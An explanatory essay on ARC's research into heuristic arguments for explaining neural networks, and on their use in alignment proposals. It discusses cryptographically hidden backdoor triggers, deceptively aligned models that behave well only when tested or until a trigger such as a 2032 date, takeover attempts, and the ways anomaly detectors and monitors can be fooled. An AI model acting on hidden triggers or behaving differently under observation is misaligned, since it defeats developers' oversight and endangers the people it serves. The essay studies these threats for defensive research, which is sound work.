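The analogy is weak evidence about cost. Someone can notice a pattern in a table of primes in an afternoon that then takes generations to explain, but the conjecture allows only a constant factor between the two times. Some patterns also remain unexplained. ARC has publicised a series of posts about obstacles to its plans by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. One of his examples is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic argument for it.

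One commenter on Christiano's post called the plan a bet on P = NP, and Christiano replied that the two aren't really related. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find any short argument that a fast verifier accepts. The train-and-explain version of the plan requires less, because E only has to explain networks that a training algorithm has found and can follow how the algorithm found them.

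The plan still requires something that nobody can currently do. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* acknowledges that the plan effectively requires progress in interpretability, but suggests that a precise goal might make it possible to automate interpretability with gradient descent and other kinds of search.

### What finished weights can hide

ARC does not rely on waiting until training is over to analyse the network, though this would be simpler, for a reason that comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs are equally long and always give the same output, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer describes the effect more loosely, saying that an observer of the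 finished code can efficiently learn only its input-output behaviour. He writes that if someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

A standard cryptographic argument shows how a program could hide a secret trigger. Let g be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits into 2n bits, and fix a string y of 2n bits. The program outputs 1 if g(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

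1. Suppose y is random. There are 2²ⁿ possible strings and g can produce at most 2ⁿ of them, so almost certainly no input gives y. The program then always outputs 0. After obfuscation, no efficient test can distinguish it from an equally long program that simply outputs 0.
2. Now suppose instead that y = g(k) for a secret random string k. The program outputs 1 on the input k. But no efficient test can distinguish g(k) from a random string, so the obfuscated program still looks like one that always outputs 0.

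An efficient analysis of the finished code therefore can't reveal whether there is a trigger. This matters if the inputs might come from someone who knows k, but not if they are random, because a random input is the trigger with probability about 2⁻ⁿ and 0 is an excellent estimate.

Anyone who had watched the programmer write this program would have seen k and could have put it in the argument. ARC wants the explaining algorithm to watch training in the same way, adding each new fact to the argument as the network learns it. Winer's examples of such facts are that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and that certain Go positions call for certain moves. He thinks it is probably completely infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished network, but likely to be possible to extract them from the training process.

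### Is watching the training enough?

Watching the training avoids the cryptographic obstacle, since the argument for hidden triggers assumes that the observer sees only the finished code. But a training record can still be hard to interpret. In the examples with k and the primes, the secret appears in plain form at a known moment, whereas each step of gradient descent changes a great many weights slightly, and a single piece of knowledge may take shape over thousands of steps. Having a complete record of the computation doesn't give E an explanation of the network, just as running a program one step at a time doesn't explain why the program works.

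The conjecture says that an explaining algorithm E exists for each training algorithm T, but it doesn't limit the computation needed to find E. Suppose T is itself an obfuscated program that contains k and builds it into the network. The conjecture can still hold, because E may depend on T and can have k written into its own code. But a person who had only T would have no feasible way to write E. The conjecture therefore replaces the search for an argument about each network with a search for an explaining algorithm for each training algorithm. This may be acceptable for gradient descent, which is public and well understood, and for which researchers might have to find E only once.

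A developer might have no record of a network's earlier training, for example if it trained the network years ago and is now only continuing the training. According to Matolcsi, ARC thought this could make the plan fail, and that the developer might have to train a new network from scratch.

### Arguments that nobody checks

The train-and-explain version allows E to make claims that the estimator can't verify. ARC gives two reasons for accepting this.

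The accuracy guarantee is an average over training runs, so if someone proved that E's arguments lead to accurate estimates on average, no one would need to inspect the argument from any particular run.

Requiring proof would also exclude some true and relevant claims. In the fourth section's example, each θ gives a different random function, and someone picks a θ with an extreme average output. If T picks θ this way, E can include that fact in the argument, and the estimator can correct for it. But there is no short proof that this particular θ is so unusual, and the only way to confirm it is to measure the average.

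This is why ARC would allow the estimator |θ| times as much computation if the main principle required verifiable arguments. If T has unlimited computation, it can choose from all 2^|θ| settings of |θ| one-bit parameters, and the squared deviation of the most extreme average from ½ grows in proportion to |θ|.

By the same calculation, verification could take much less computation when T makes only a limited number of attempts. If T tries a million values of θ and keeps the one with the highest average output, that average will typically be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. Its squared deviation is about 24 times as large as for a random θ, so a factor of about 24 would be enough. But the calculation covers only selection by trial and error among random functions, and gradient descent doesn't choose θ that way.

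Without verification, the reliability of the estimate depends on where the argument comes from. The guarantee applies to the output of E on the actual training run, so anyone who relies on the estimate has to run E themselves or trust whoever did.

### A network with a trained second layer

In 2025, ARC reported its first serious attempt at a trained network. The network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons and a single output. The first layer of weights is random, and the second layer, v, may be any list of n₁ numbers. For every v, the estimator has to match sampling on average over the random first layer. ARC then asks for an algorithm that takes a full record of how gradient descent trained v and derives the argument in time proportional to the record's length.

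Cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants, which are the largest ones for some choices of v, so ARC instead approximates f, the value that enters the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The argument consists of the coefficients of f written in terms of Hermite polynomials, with one table of n₀ᵈ entries for each degree d.

The estimator then has to turn the tables into the cumulants of f, from which it can calculate the average output. If f has only linear and quadratic parts, it can be written as

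f(x) = b·x + ½ Σ C_ij(x_i x_j − δ_ij),

as in the half-space algorithm. Its variance is b·b + ½ tr(C²) and its third cumulant is 3b·(Cb) + tr(C³), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a table. Each term multiplies several copies of the tables together and sums over the indices they share. Mathematicians call such a pattern a tensor network. When f has parts of every degree, the number of these patterns is infinite.

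The tables fit into the argument as long as 1/ε² is less than n₁. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, v has a million entries, so an argument of the same length has room for the degree-3 table, which has 100³, or one million, entries. ARC also believes that an algorithm can learn the tables during training. This is plausible because f is a sum of the hidden neurons' outputs weighted by v, so the coefficients are proportional to v and each change to v adds something to the tables. The post doesn't say how long such an update would take.

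Adding up the infinite sum was still an open problem in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, one run of the network takes long enough for the estimator to approximate the sum by brute force. For smaller but still large layers, ARC hoped to recognise and skip the patterns that contribute almost nothing. A pattern contributes substantially only if every table in it has a large operator norm, which measures how much the table can stretch a vector. In the discussion of *ARC progress update*, an ARC researcher wrote that this sum arises only for networks with one hidden layer, and that ARC was now working on deeper ones.

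Even a full solution would cover only a limited kind of learning, because the hidden neurons keep their random weights. Training can change how much each neuron contributes to the output, but not what it detects. ARC calls the setting "fairly narrow" and lists deeper networks and training both layers as possible next steps.

### Very small trained networks

ARC has also studied networks that are trained throughout but extremely small. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. In the family ARC has studied most closely, each network reads a sequence of random Gaussian numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. The goal is to deduce how often a network is right.

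ARC judges an explanation by comparing it with sampling and by surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of surprise remain. An event with probability 2⁻ᵏ carries k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise of everything checked in the explanation, plus the surprise of the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

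The smallest network in the study has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two outputs. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each this difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive numbers a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that guarantees a correct answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach this accuracy, while the deduction takes a few operations.

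| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them exceed 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients in two regions agree to one part in 2¹¹ | 22 bits |
| The accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. ARC did not measure this amount. The only firm upper limit it mentions is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each weight takes 32 bits.

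The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking every region soon becomes impossible. ARC used approximate symmetries between the weights to reduce the work for a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input, but this was not enough for a 432-parameter network that takes ten.

| Parameters | Numbers read | Accuracy | Compared with sampling | Fully understood? |
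|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much more efficient | yes, in ARC's view |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly equal | more or less, but less clearly |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate | no |

ARC found out what some of the third network's 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Four others combine similar maxima, and two of these four leave out one earlier number. Maxima that leave out a number are useful because, when that number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and the approximation errors add up. None of this led to an adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

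Sampling needs very little computation for the 432-parameter network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take 29 million and estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has issued a public challenge to match this. A method has to succeed on average over many noisy copies of the network, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck.

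A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have computed the accuracy of this network exactly from its weights. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The reported value, 0.953019, matches a sampled one to all six decimal places, but an independent sample would typically come that close only after tens of billions of runs. The calculation may therefore sort the errors in a given sample into categories rather than predict them.

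Even the successes are little evidence that search is computationally feasible, because ARC's researchers worked out the explanations themselves from the finished weights, without an algorithm that tracked the training. These networks are also recurrent, so the theorems for random networks wouldn't cover them even before training. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He added that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

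### Structure as compression

ARC's idea, described in the fourth section, is to compress a program until no structure is left and then treat the result as random. For a trained network, the argument could describe a special distribution of weights from which the actual weights look like a random draw. For example, if training had made the second half of a layer's neurons copies of the first half, the argument would include this fact, and the estimator would treat only the first half as random. This would turn a question about one particular network into an average-case question, the kind ARC has learned to solve.

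Winer relates this to two measures of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Its sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A long random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because "a random string of this length" describes everything important about it. Ideally, an argument would capture the sophisticated part, and the estimator would handle the rest.

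Neither measure limits how long the program runs, which is a serious gap if the estimator has to use the program. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed reproduces the network. This program is a very short argument, but the estimator would have to repeat the training to use it. Winer suggests that the argument might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

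This idea may be connected to the plan to watch training, since a program that generates the network also describes how the network came about. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection. ARC also doesn't know whether an algorithm could find the compressed version during training. When it proposed the approach in 2025, it called this question unclear but worth exploring.

ARC now thinks the approach doesn't work quite as first described. Suppose a network begins by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its weights, and then uses only the result. The result might have a simple structure even though the weights look random. A useful argument would have to compress the result, and compressing the weights could miss that structure entirely.

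### What should a limited search explain first?

Matolcsi's main criticism, from 2025, concerns how to divide the computation available for finding explanations. ARC was then planning to define a score for the quality of an explanation and to improve that score by an automated search with a fixed limit on computation. The search would start with whatever was most important and easiest to explain, and it would have to explain everything that could conceal deceptive behaviour before reaching the limit.

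A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training data. Nothing inside the network explains this any further, so the search for an argument should treat it as a brute fact. But if the search treats facts as brute too freely, it could do the same with the fact that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, and miss the possibility that the model behaves well only because it is being tested.

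If the search accepts too few brute facts, it could waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search for such explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and this could take arbitrarily longer than training. Matolcsi saw no good plan for a score that would avoid accepting either too many or too few brute facts, and doubted that one was possible.

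An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan no longer needs such a score. ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m instead of a single one, where m is the amount of computation available. The argument has to describe all the structure the network has learned, in about as many numbers as the network has parameters. This one argument should be enough for the estimators to answer typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of argument. Unstructured details don't belong in the argument, and the estimator works through more of them as m grows.

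The reply also greatly reduces the number of brute facts. ARC used to think it might have to treat a chess program's valuation of a queen at nine pawns as a brute fact. It now expects to deduce how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than it could by playing games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which name follows "Barack", would still come from data.

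This is a good answer to what the argument should contain. It removes the need to rank topics by importance and gives a clear test, which is whether the estimates are as accurate as sampling. The apples and the Moon are also less of a problem, because if the network stores the two facts separately, an estimator can take both from the network's weights without a theory that connects them.

The reply doesn't show that E can complete the search within its limit, which is still a constant times the computation of training. If some of the structure takes longer to find than it took to learn, E will have to leave part of it out, which again raises the question of what to leave out. The researcher who replied avoids this problem only by assuming that explaining takes about as little computation as learning, which Christiano considers less than 50% likely. The researcher acknowledges that the new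 plan looks much more ambitious and that its difficulty has moved to the earlier steps.

The reply also concedes that a similar choice remains for real-world data, where ARC must decide which facts to model. It proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's training loss and preferring simple facts to complicated ones. "The model always behaves well" would be about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify. ARC can't test this proposal until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as the tasks in AlgZoo, where every fact has an explanation in principle.

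So far ARC can't do that beyond the smallest cases. In the same year as the new formulation, Winer admitted that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type (the fourth section quotes part of the admission). As of October 2026, ARC had announced on its blog no later result on trained networks, and its public contest with AIcrowd is limited to random networks.

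## What does the cost mean for alignment proposals that rely on heuristic arguments?

ARC wants to explain trained networks so that it can train AI systems not to cause catastrophes, even in situations that testers can't reproduce. Its main proposal is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Two related proposals, mechanistic anomaly detection and safe distillation, would check a model's individual outputs. All three proposals assume that good heuristic arguments exist. They also need a fast estimator, and the more often it has to run, the faster it must be.

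### Training against an estimated probability of catastrophe

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives an example of deceptive alignment, which means behaving well only until a chance comes to do otherwise. In his example, a language model checks everything it reads for signs of the date. It behaves as its developers want until the year seems to be 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could give the model newspaper articles dated 2032, but a capable model might detect from inconsistent details that it is being tested.

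The Alignment Research Center starts from a scheme with three parts:

1. Build a catastrophe detector C, which reads an output of the model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C could be a group of language models that investigate each output at length.
2. Search for a probability distribution D over inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible.
3. At the same time, train M to make catastrophes under D as unlikely as possible.

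Both the search and the training need the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D, which is the probability of a catastrophe.

In ordinary adversarial training, testers look for specific inputs on which the model fails. If they specify a distribution of inputs instead, they can leave open whatever they don't know. For example, they can't write a convincing article from 2032 without knowing who will be president, but they can fill in the name and other uncertain details at random. Perhaps one combination in a trillion would convince the model, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. An estimator that works from the weights might still find that a catastrophe follows whenever three particular neurons fire together, even if nobody has found an input that makes them do so.

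The fourth section's example of three independent conditions comes from this proposal. In the example, C returns 1 only if all three conditions hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. Knowing that they are independent, one can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸, from three million runs, a million for each condition, instead of about 10¹⁸.

This estimate is very rough, because a million runs produce only about one occurrence of each condition. A hundred million runs per condition would produce about a hundred occurrences, enough to estimate each probability to within about 10% and the product to within about 17%. All three conditions would then take 300 million runs, about three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸. ARC hopes to need fewer by also deducing the probability of each condition from the structure of the network.

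The reduction in computation depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A single hidden trigger could produce all three conditions at once, and the heuristic argument would have to include that trigger.

### Why matching sampling is not enough

The matching sampling principle, even if true, wouldn't be enough to make this proposal work. A yes-or-no event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ has a variance of almost exactly 10⁻¹⁸, and the principle allows a squared error of ε² times the variance. To keep the typical error below the probability, the squared error must be at most 10⁻³⁶, so ε² must be at most 10⁻¹⁸. The principle then allows the estimator to take as long as 10¹⁸ runs. The proposal therefore also relies on ARC's expectation that the same estimator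 would far outperform sampling on trained networks.

Someone also has to find the argument. An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, relative to the cost of building it without the safety measures. If finding the argument takes as much computation as training the network, the tax is 100%, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Running the estimator adds to the tax on top of that 100%, and it has to be run repeatedly because M and D both keep changing.

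Suppose training takes a million steps and each step processes 1,000 examples, or a billion runs of the model in total. If an estimate takes as much compute as three million runs, making one at every step would add 3,000 times the compute used for training. Making one every 1,000 steps would still add three times the training compute, and the estimate would be out of date most of the time. For estimates at every step to at most double the total compute, each could take no more than the equivalent of 1,000 runs.

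The detector, C, makes this harder because ARC expects it to be much slower than M, which is why a developer couldn't just run C on every output after release. In the matching sampling principle, one run means generating an input, running M and then running C. If C takes 1,000 times as long as M, even an estimate as fast as one run takes about as long as an entire training step.

If good arguments exist but the estimator is slow, the developer would have to go back to sampling. Sampling would almost never find a catastrophe, so training would have nothing to improve.

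### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on trained transformers with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn independently at random. The stand-in for a catastrophe was the model ranking a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next.

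The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was given about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The true probabilities were estimated by running the model a billion times. The rarest tokens appear only about once in that many runs, so the estimates for them are rough.

They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, this is

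p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, so an estimator can't do well by assigning rare events a probability of 0, as it could under mean squared error.

The experiment compared five methods:

- **Naive sampling** counts how often the target appears in ordinary runs. For events this rare, Hilton says, that amounts to guessing a constant.
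- **A Gaussian fit** models the network's final internal values as Gaussian and calculates how often the target would come out on top.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition** splits each observed set of final values into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part.
- **Importance sampling with reweighted tokens** draws more of the tokens that seem likely to produce the target.
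- **Importance sampling with a guided random walk** changes the input one step at a time, favouring changes that seem to make the target more likely.

Quadratic logit decomposition was developed from the Gaussian fit, which described most values well but not the extremes that produce rare outputs. It splits the values from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs give ten billion combinations. It doesn't have to check them one by one, because the first part varies along a single direction. For any given second part, the model outputs the target when the first part falls within some interval. After sorting the first parts once, the program can quickly count how many fall in each interval.

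Importance sampling draws some inputs more often than the original distribution would, then gives them less weight to compensate. Suppose the target has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution, and a new distribution raises this to one in a hundred by making each successful input 10,000 times more likely. In 100,000 runs, the target appears about 1,000 times. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000, so the weighted total is 0.1, and dividing by the number of runs gives an estimate of one in a million. The estimate can be inaccurate if the new distribution concentrates on a few successful inputs and rarely samples the rest.

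The two importance sampling methods performed best, quadratic logit decomposition was in the middle, and naive sampling and the Gaussian fit were worst. The errors varied greatly between input distributions.

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, calls this a negative result for ARC's methods. He is right, but the test covered only a very simple form of ARC's idea. Quadratic logit decomposition still runs the model on samples and uses only its last layer, so its estimates involve almost no deduction from the weights. The test also suited importance sampling, because nobody had tried to hide the inputs that produced the target. If those inputs had been strings that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long row of zeros, searching with gradients wouldn't have found them.

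After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it could prove results. Deduction has since done well on these networks, including on rare events. Hilton acknowledged in October 2025 that ARC had not shown deduction could match sampling on realistic transformers.

### Checking whether an output looks good for the usual reason

The training scheme also assumes that nobody can fool the detector. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses this with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A machine learning system predicts what the cameras will show. The problem is to distinguish cases where the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay.

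Mechanistic anomaly detection would start with trusted examples in which nobody has tampered with anything. It would find an argument for why the cameras show the diamond in these examples, and that argument should include the fact that the diamond is there. On each new input, it would check whether the same argument accounts for the picture. If a thief has replaced the camera feed, the picture looks the same but the reason for it is different.

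ARC would combine this anomaly check with the catastrophe detector, C. Let A(x) be 1 if C reports no catastrophe on input x but for an unusual reason. M then learns to minimise the average of max(C(M(x)), A(x)), so it gains nothing by fooling C in a new way. The estimator has to handle both A and C throughout training. As a safeguard after release, the anomaly check would have to run on every output. If each check took 100 times as long as producing the output, running the system would take about 100 times as long.

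This proposal also needs a stronger existence claim than the others. Every regularity must have a short argument, and there must also be a definite answer to whether the same argument applies to a new case. A regularity might have several good arguments, only some of which apply to the new case, and no conjecture so far rules this out.

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI guard that has never encountered nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the guard builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for an unusual reason. ARC agrees that such cases would cause false alarms. Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common and suspects that even a new kind of drill could cause one.

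ARC's proposed remedy uses the fact that partial tampering tends to make the camera feeds contradict each other. If an honest guard carries out only half of its plan, the diamond may be stolen, but every camera will show the same thing. If a dishonest guard carries out only half of a plan to fake the feeds, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A predictor could therefore work out what the cameras would show for different subsets of the guard's actions and look for contradictions.

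A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, too many to try for every output. Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably get around this, and worries more about cases where the test is wrong. If the robber is the one attacking the cameras, an honest guard that carries out half of its actions may protect only half of the cameras. Their pictures then conflict, and the test wrongly attributes the tampering to the guard. The test could also miss a dishonest guard that hires people to do the tampering, because carrying out half of its own actions might lead to complete tampering or none.

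Deceptive alignment poses a further problem. A power-seeking model may behave well in testing and attack later, in both cases because doing so helps it gain power. In one sense, then, it attacks for the same reason it behaved well.

In 2026 ARC listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and said it was "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has managed to state the underlying idea as a precise conjecture, so the amount of computation it would require is not yet well defined.

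Researchers outside ARC have tried simpler versions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs that differ substantially from the training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. They don't need a heuristic argument, so their results are evidence that internal features can be useful, but not that ARC's version is feasible.

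### Safe distillation

In safe distillation, a developer trains a fast model U to give the same answers as a slower model T, which the developer trusts. U might copy T only during training, so the goal is a program that detects when U's answer differs from T's, in about the time U takes to answer. This goal doesn't require defining what counts as an unusual reason.

A developer can already do this for a sample of answers. Suppose T takes 1,000 times as much computation as U. Checking one answer in a thousand then doubles the total computation, and quickly shows whether U often disagrees with T. But if U does something disastrous only once, when it has the opportunity, the check has only a one in a thousand chance of covering that answer. Checking every answer would catch it, but then the developer would gain nothing from having trained U.

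An argument that is slow to evaluate is therefore useless for the proposal. The proposal needs an argument for why U and T agree, a way to find it with a practical amount of compute while U is learning, and a way to check it against each new answer without running T. This is possible in principle, because U has learned to predict T's answers and may contain the necessary information.

Matolcsi doubts that anyone could find such an argument. As an extreme example, he compares a fast neural network that plays chess with a trusted program that examines every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but the program takes exponential time, and nothing in its calculation obviously corresponds to the network's neurons. He expects a similar gap between a model that answers at once and one that reasons at length, especially if they can also search the internet or consult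 people.

His example does not show that an argument is impossible. According to ARC, it should be possible to predict by deduction how often a chess network wins, without playing the games. But a win rate is an average over many games, and safe distillation requires knowing whether a particular move is sound. Safe distillation is not one of the five ingredients of the plan ARC set out in 2026.

### Inputs that nobody can describe exactly

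Each of these proposals depends on what inputs the model receives. The theorems for random networks assume Gaussian inputs, but there is no formula for the messages that people send to a chatbot, and developers have only examples of them.

This is the only case in which ARC lets an estimator learn from samples, and even here the estimator can do better than counting how often the event occurs in them. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to the estimator. We want to know how often a number exceeds 3. The true probability is about 0.00135. With 1,000 examples, counting the cases above 3 gives an answer that is typically off by 0.0012, almost as much as the probability itself. Using the same examples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the probability from the Gaussian formula, reduces the typical error to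 about 0.00014. The squared error of both methods is inversely proportional to the number of examples, but it is about 70 times smaller for the second.

The improvement comes from knowing that the distribution is Gaussian. Such knowledge is much harder to get for real messages. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) considers a model that behaves catastrophically if a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 examples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2/10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the people who write the messages, so no analysis of the model's weights is certain to reveal it.

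ARC's position in 2025 was that the estimator needed only as much information about such relations as the model had. Matolcsi finds this reasonable as a safety standard, since a model can't base a plan on a pattern it hasn't learned. But accepting this standard means giving up on predicting how often a model will misbehave by accident, because the model probably has no information about that either.

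One could instead train a second network to generate realistic inputs from random numbers. The generator, the model and the detector then precisely define the probability of a catastrophe. A commenter on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued that this need not take much compute, because if explaining a network adds only a small factor to the compute needed to train it, the same is true of the generator. But the generator has to learn from real examples, so explaining it raises the same problem.

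The problem of real data also arises when a model uses tools. If a model uses a calculator, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the calculator gives correct results. ARC plans to learn such facts from data as well. It says it has spent very little time on this problem, but now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions.

### Could the plan fail even if good arguments exist?

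Some objections would apply even if every network had a short argument and ARC could find it. One is that a model could misbehave on a trigger that ordinary input distributions almost never produce. In Christiano's old example, a model behaves well until it sees the two secret prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number, and then attempts a coup. A random 1,024-bit number has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of these primes, so, Matolcsi argues, even a perfect estimator would estimate a negligible risk. Training wouldn't remove the trigger, because its effect on the estimate would be too small to distinguish from noise.

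ARC responds by allowing distributions that nobody can sample from, such as pairs of primes whose product is RSA-2048. Under this distribution, the model attempts a coup almost every time, and an estimator might be able to deduce this without access to the primes. But the compute needed for sampling is no longer a useful benchmark, because producing even one sample would require factoring RSA-2048. Matolcsi knew of no concrete method for handling such distributions.

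Even for triggers that are easier to include, someone has to find the right distribution. Matolcsi thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every input is realistic, and even harder to foresee that a model will misbehave on some of those inputs.

Matolcsi's most serious doubt is about the estimates themselves. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary. Matolcsi sees no way to estimate the probability that it replies with at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you", because a reply could reach this ending in a vast number of unlikely ways. Hilton accepts that a useful method would have to handle long conversations and even programs that the model writes and runs, a goal he calls "scarily ambitious".

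The estimator might need only the model's own expectation of when its opportunity will come, rather than the true probability. Matolcsi replies that a deceptive model would hold that expectation when it makes its plans, so analysing a whole distribution of inputs adds nothing. Extracting the expectation would mean getting the model to reveal what it knows, which is the problem ARC originally set out to solve.

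In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using the estimator to answer a different question: how likely is it that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated a given situation? He expects this probability to jump when a model begins a takeover attempt, whether or not anyone can read the model's intentions. He concedes that the approach fails if the takeover is so complete that an investigation would find nothing.

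A commenter on the same post made the more basic objection that explaining the model's computation doesn't settle whether an action is aligned, because that depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances. ARC agrees that its plan needs some definition of good behaviour, and one of its researchers, Mike Winer, calls this the most neglected part of the work. ARC would accept a definition that is precise but impractically slow to compute. This would make the philosophical problem easier, but it would make the computational problem harder because the estimator would have to predict the result of a calculation that can't be run in practice.

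In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Hilton replies to Matolcsi that he would count a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks as a success, even without the full plan. He expects such a framework to be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of networks' internals would be. On this view, the proposals above mainly serve to test and refine the framework, and ARC can revise them. The objections that worry him most are false alarms in anomaly detection, risk estimates too small to train on, and facts that can only come from data.

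Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal can't avoid the problem of real data. Hilton agreed that this is true of any realistic use in alignment. The only exception he and his colleagues found was estimating the probability of a formally defined event on formally defined inputs, which they did not find especially compelling. His reply therefore gives a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't offer a way to use the framework before someone solves the data problem.

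Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, applying the methods to models trained on real data, and answering questions that sampling can't answer. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

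### What partial success would be worth

An estimator could be too slow for training but fast enough for an occasional audit. In the earlier example, where the model runs a billion times during training, suppose one estimate takes as much compute as a hundred million runs. Computing it at every training step would take 100,000 times as much compute as the training, while computing it once before release would add 10%. The developer would also have to build up the argument during training, which takes additional compute.

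An audit could stop a dangerous release, but it wouldn't make the model safe. Christiano argues that if existing training methods have stopped working, a developer who detects misalignment by any method may have no good way to fix it. Training against the estimate is meant to provide one. A slow estimator could still help a developer choose between a few finished models or find which changes to the training method reduce the risk.

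Tools weaker than ARC's could also help. Matolcsi thinks training models against rough estimates of rare failures is promising, and hopes work on anomaly detection will yield techniques that developers can use alongside others. Hilton thinks better importance sampling could be useful in practice, even though it fails against a well-hidden trigger.

An estimator that is accurate only on average is riskier to rely on, because training can select for models that it gets wrong. Suppose a training method always produces dangerous models, and the estimator misses the danger in one out of every hundred. Testing a single model would catch the danger 99% of the time, but a developer who keeps training new models until one passes will end up with a dangerous model after about a hundred attempts. Gradient descent could find such a model much sooner, because it adjusts the weights in whatever direction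 lowers the estimated danger.

The train-and-explain conjecture offers some protection because it covers every training algorithm, including those that exploit the estimator's errors. But it bounds only the average error over training runs, so the estimate could still be badly wrong for a few of them. Using the estimate during training also creates a circularity, because the training algorithm needs the argument at every step and the argument has to describe what that algorithm is doing.

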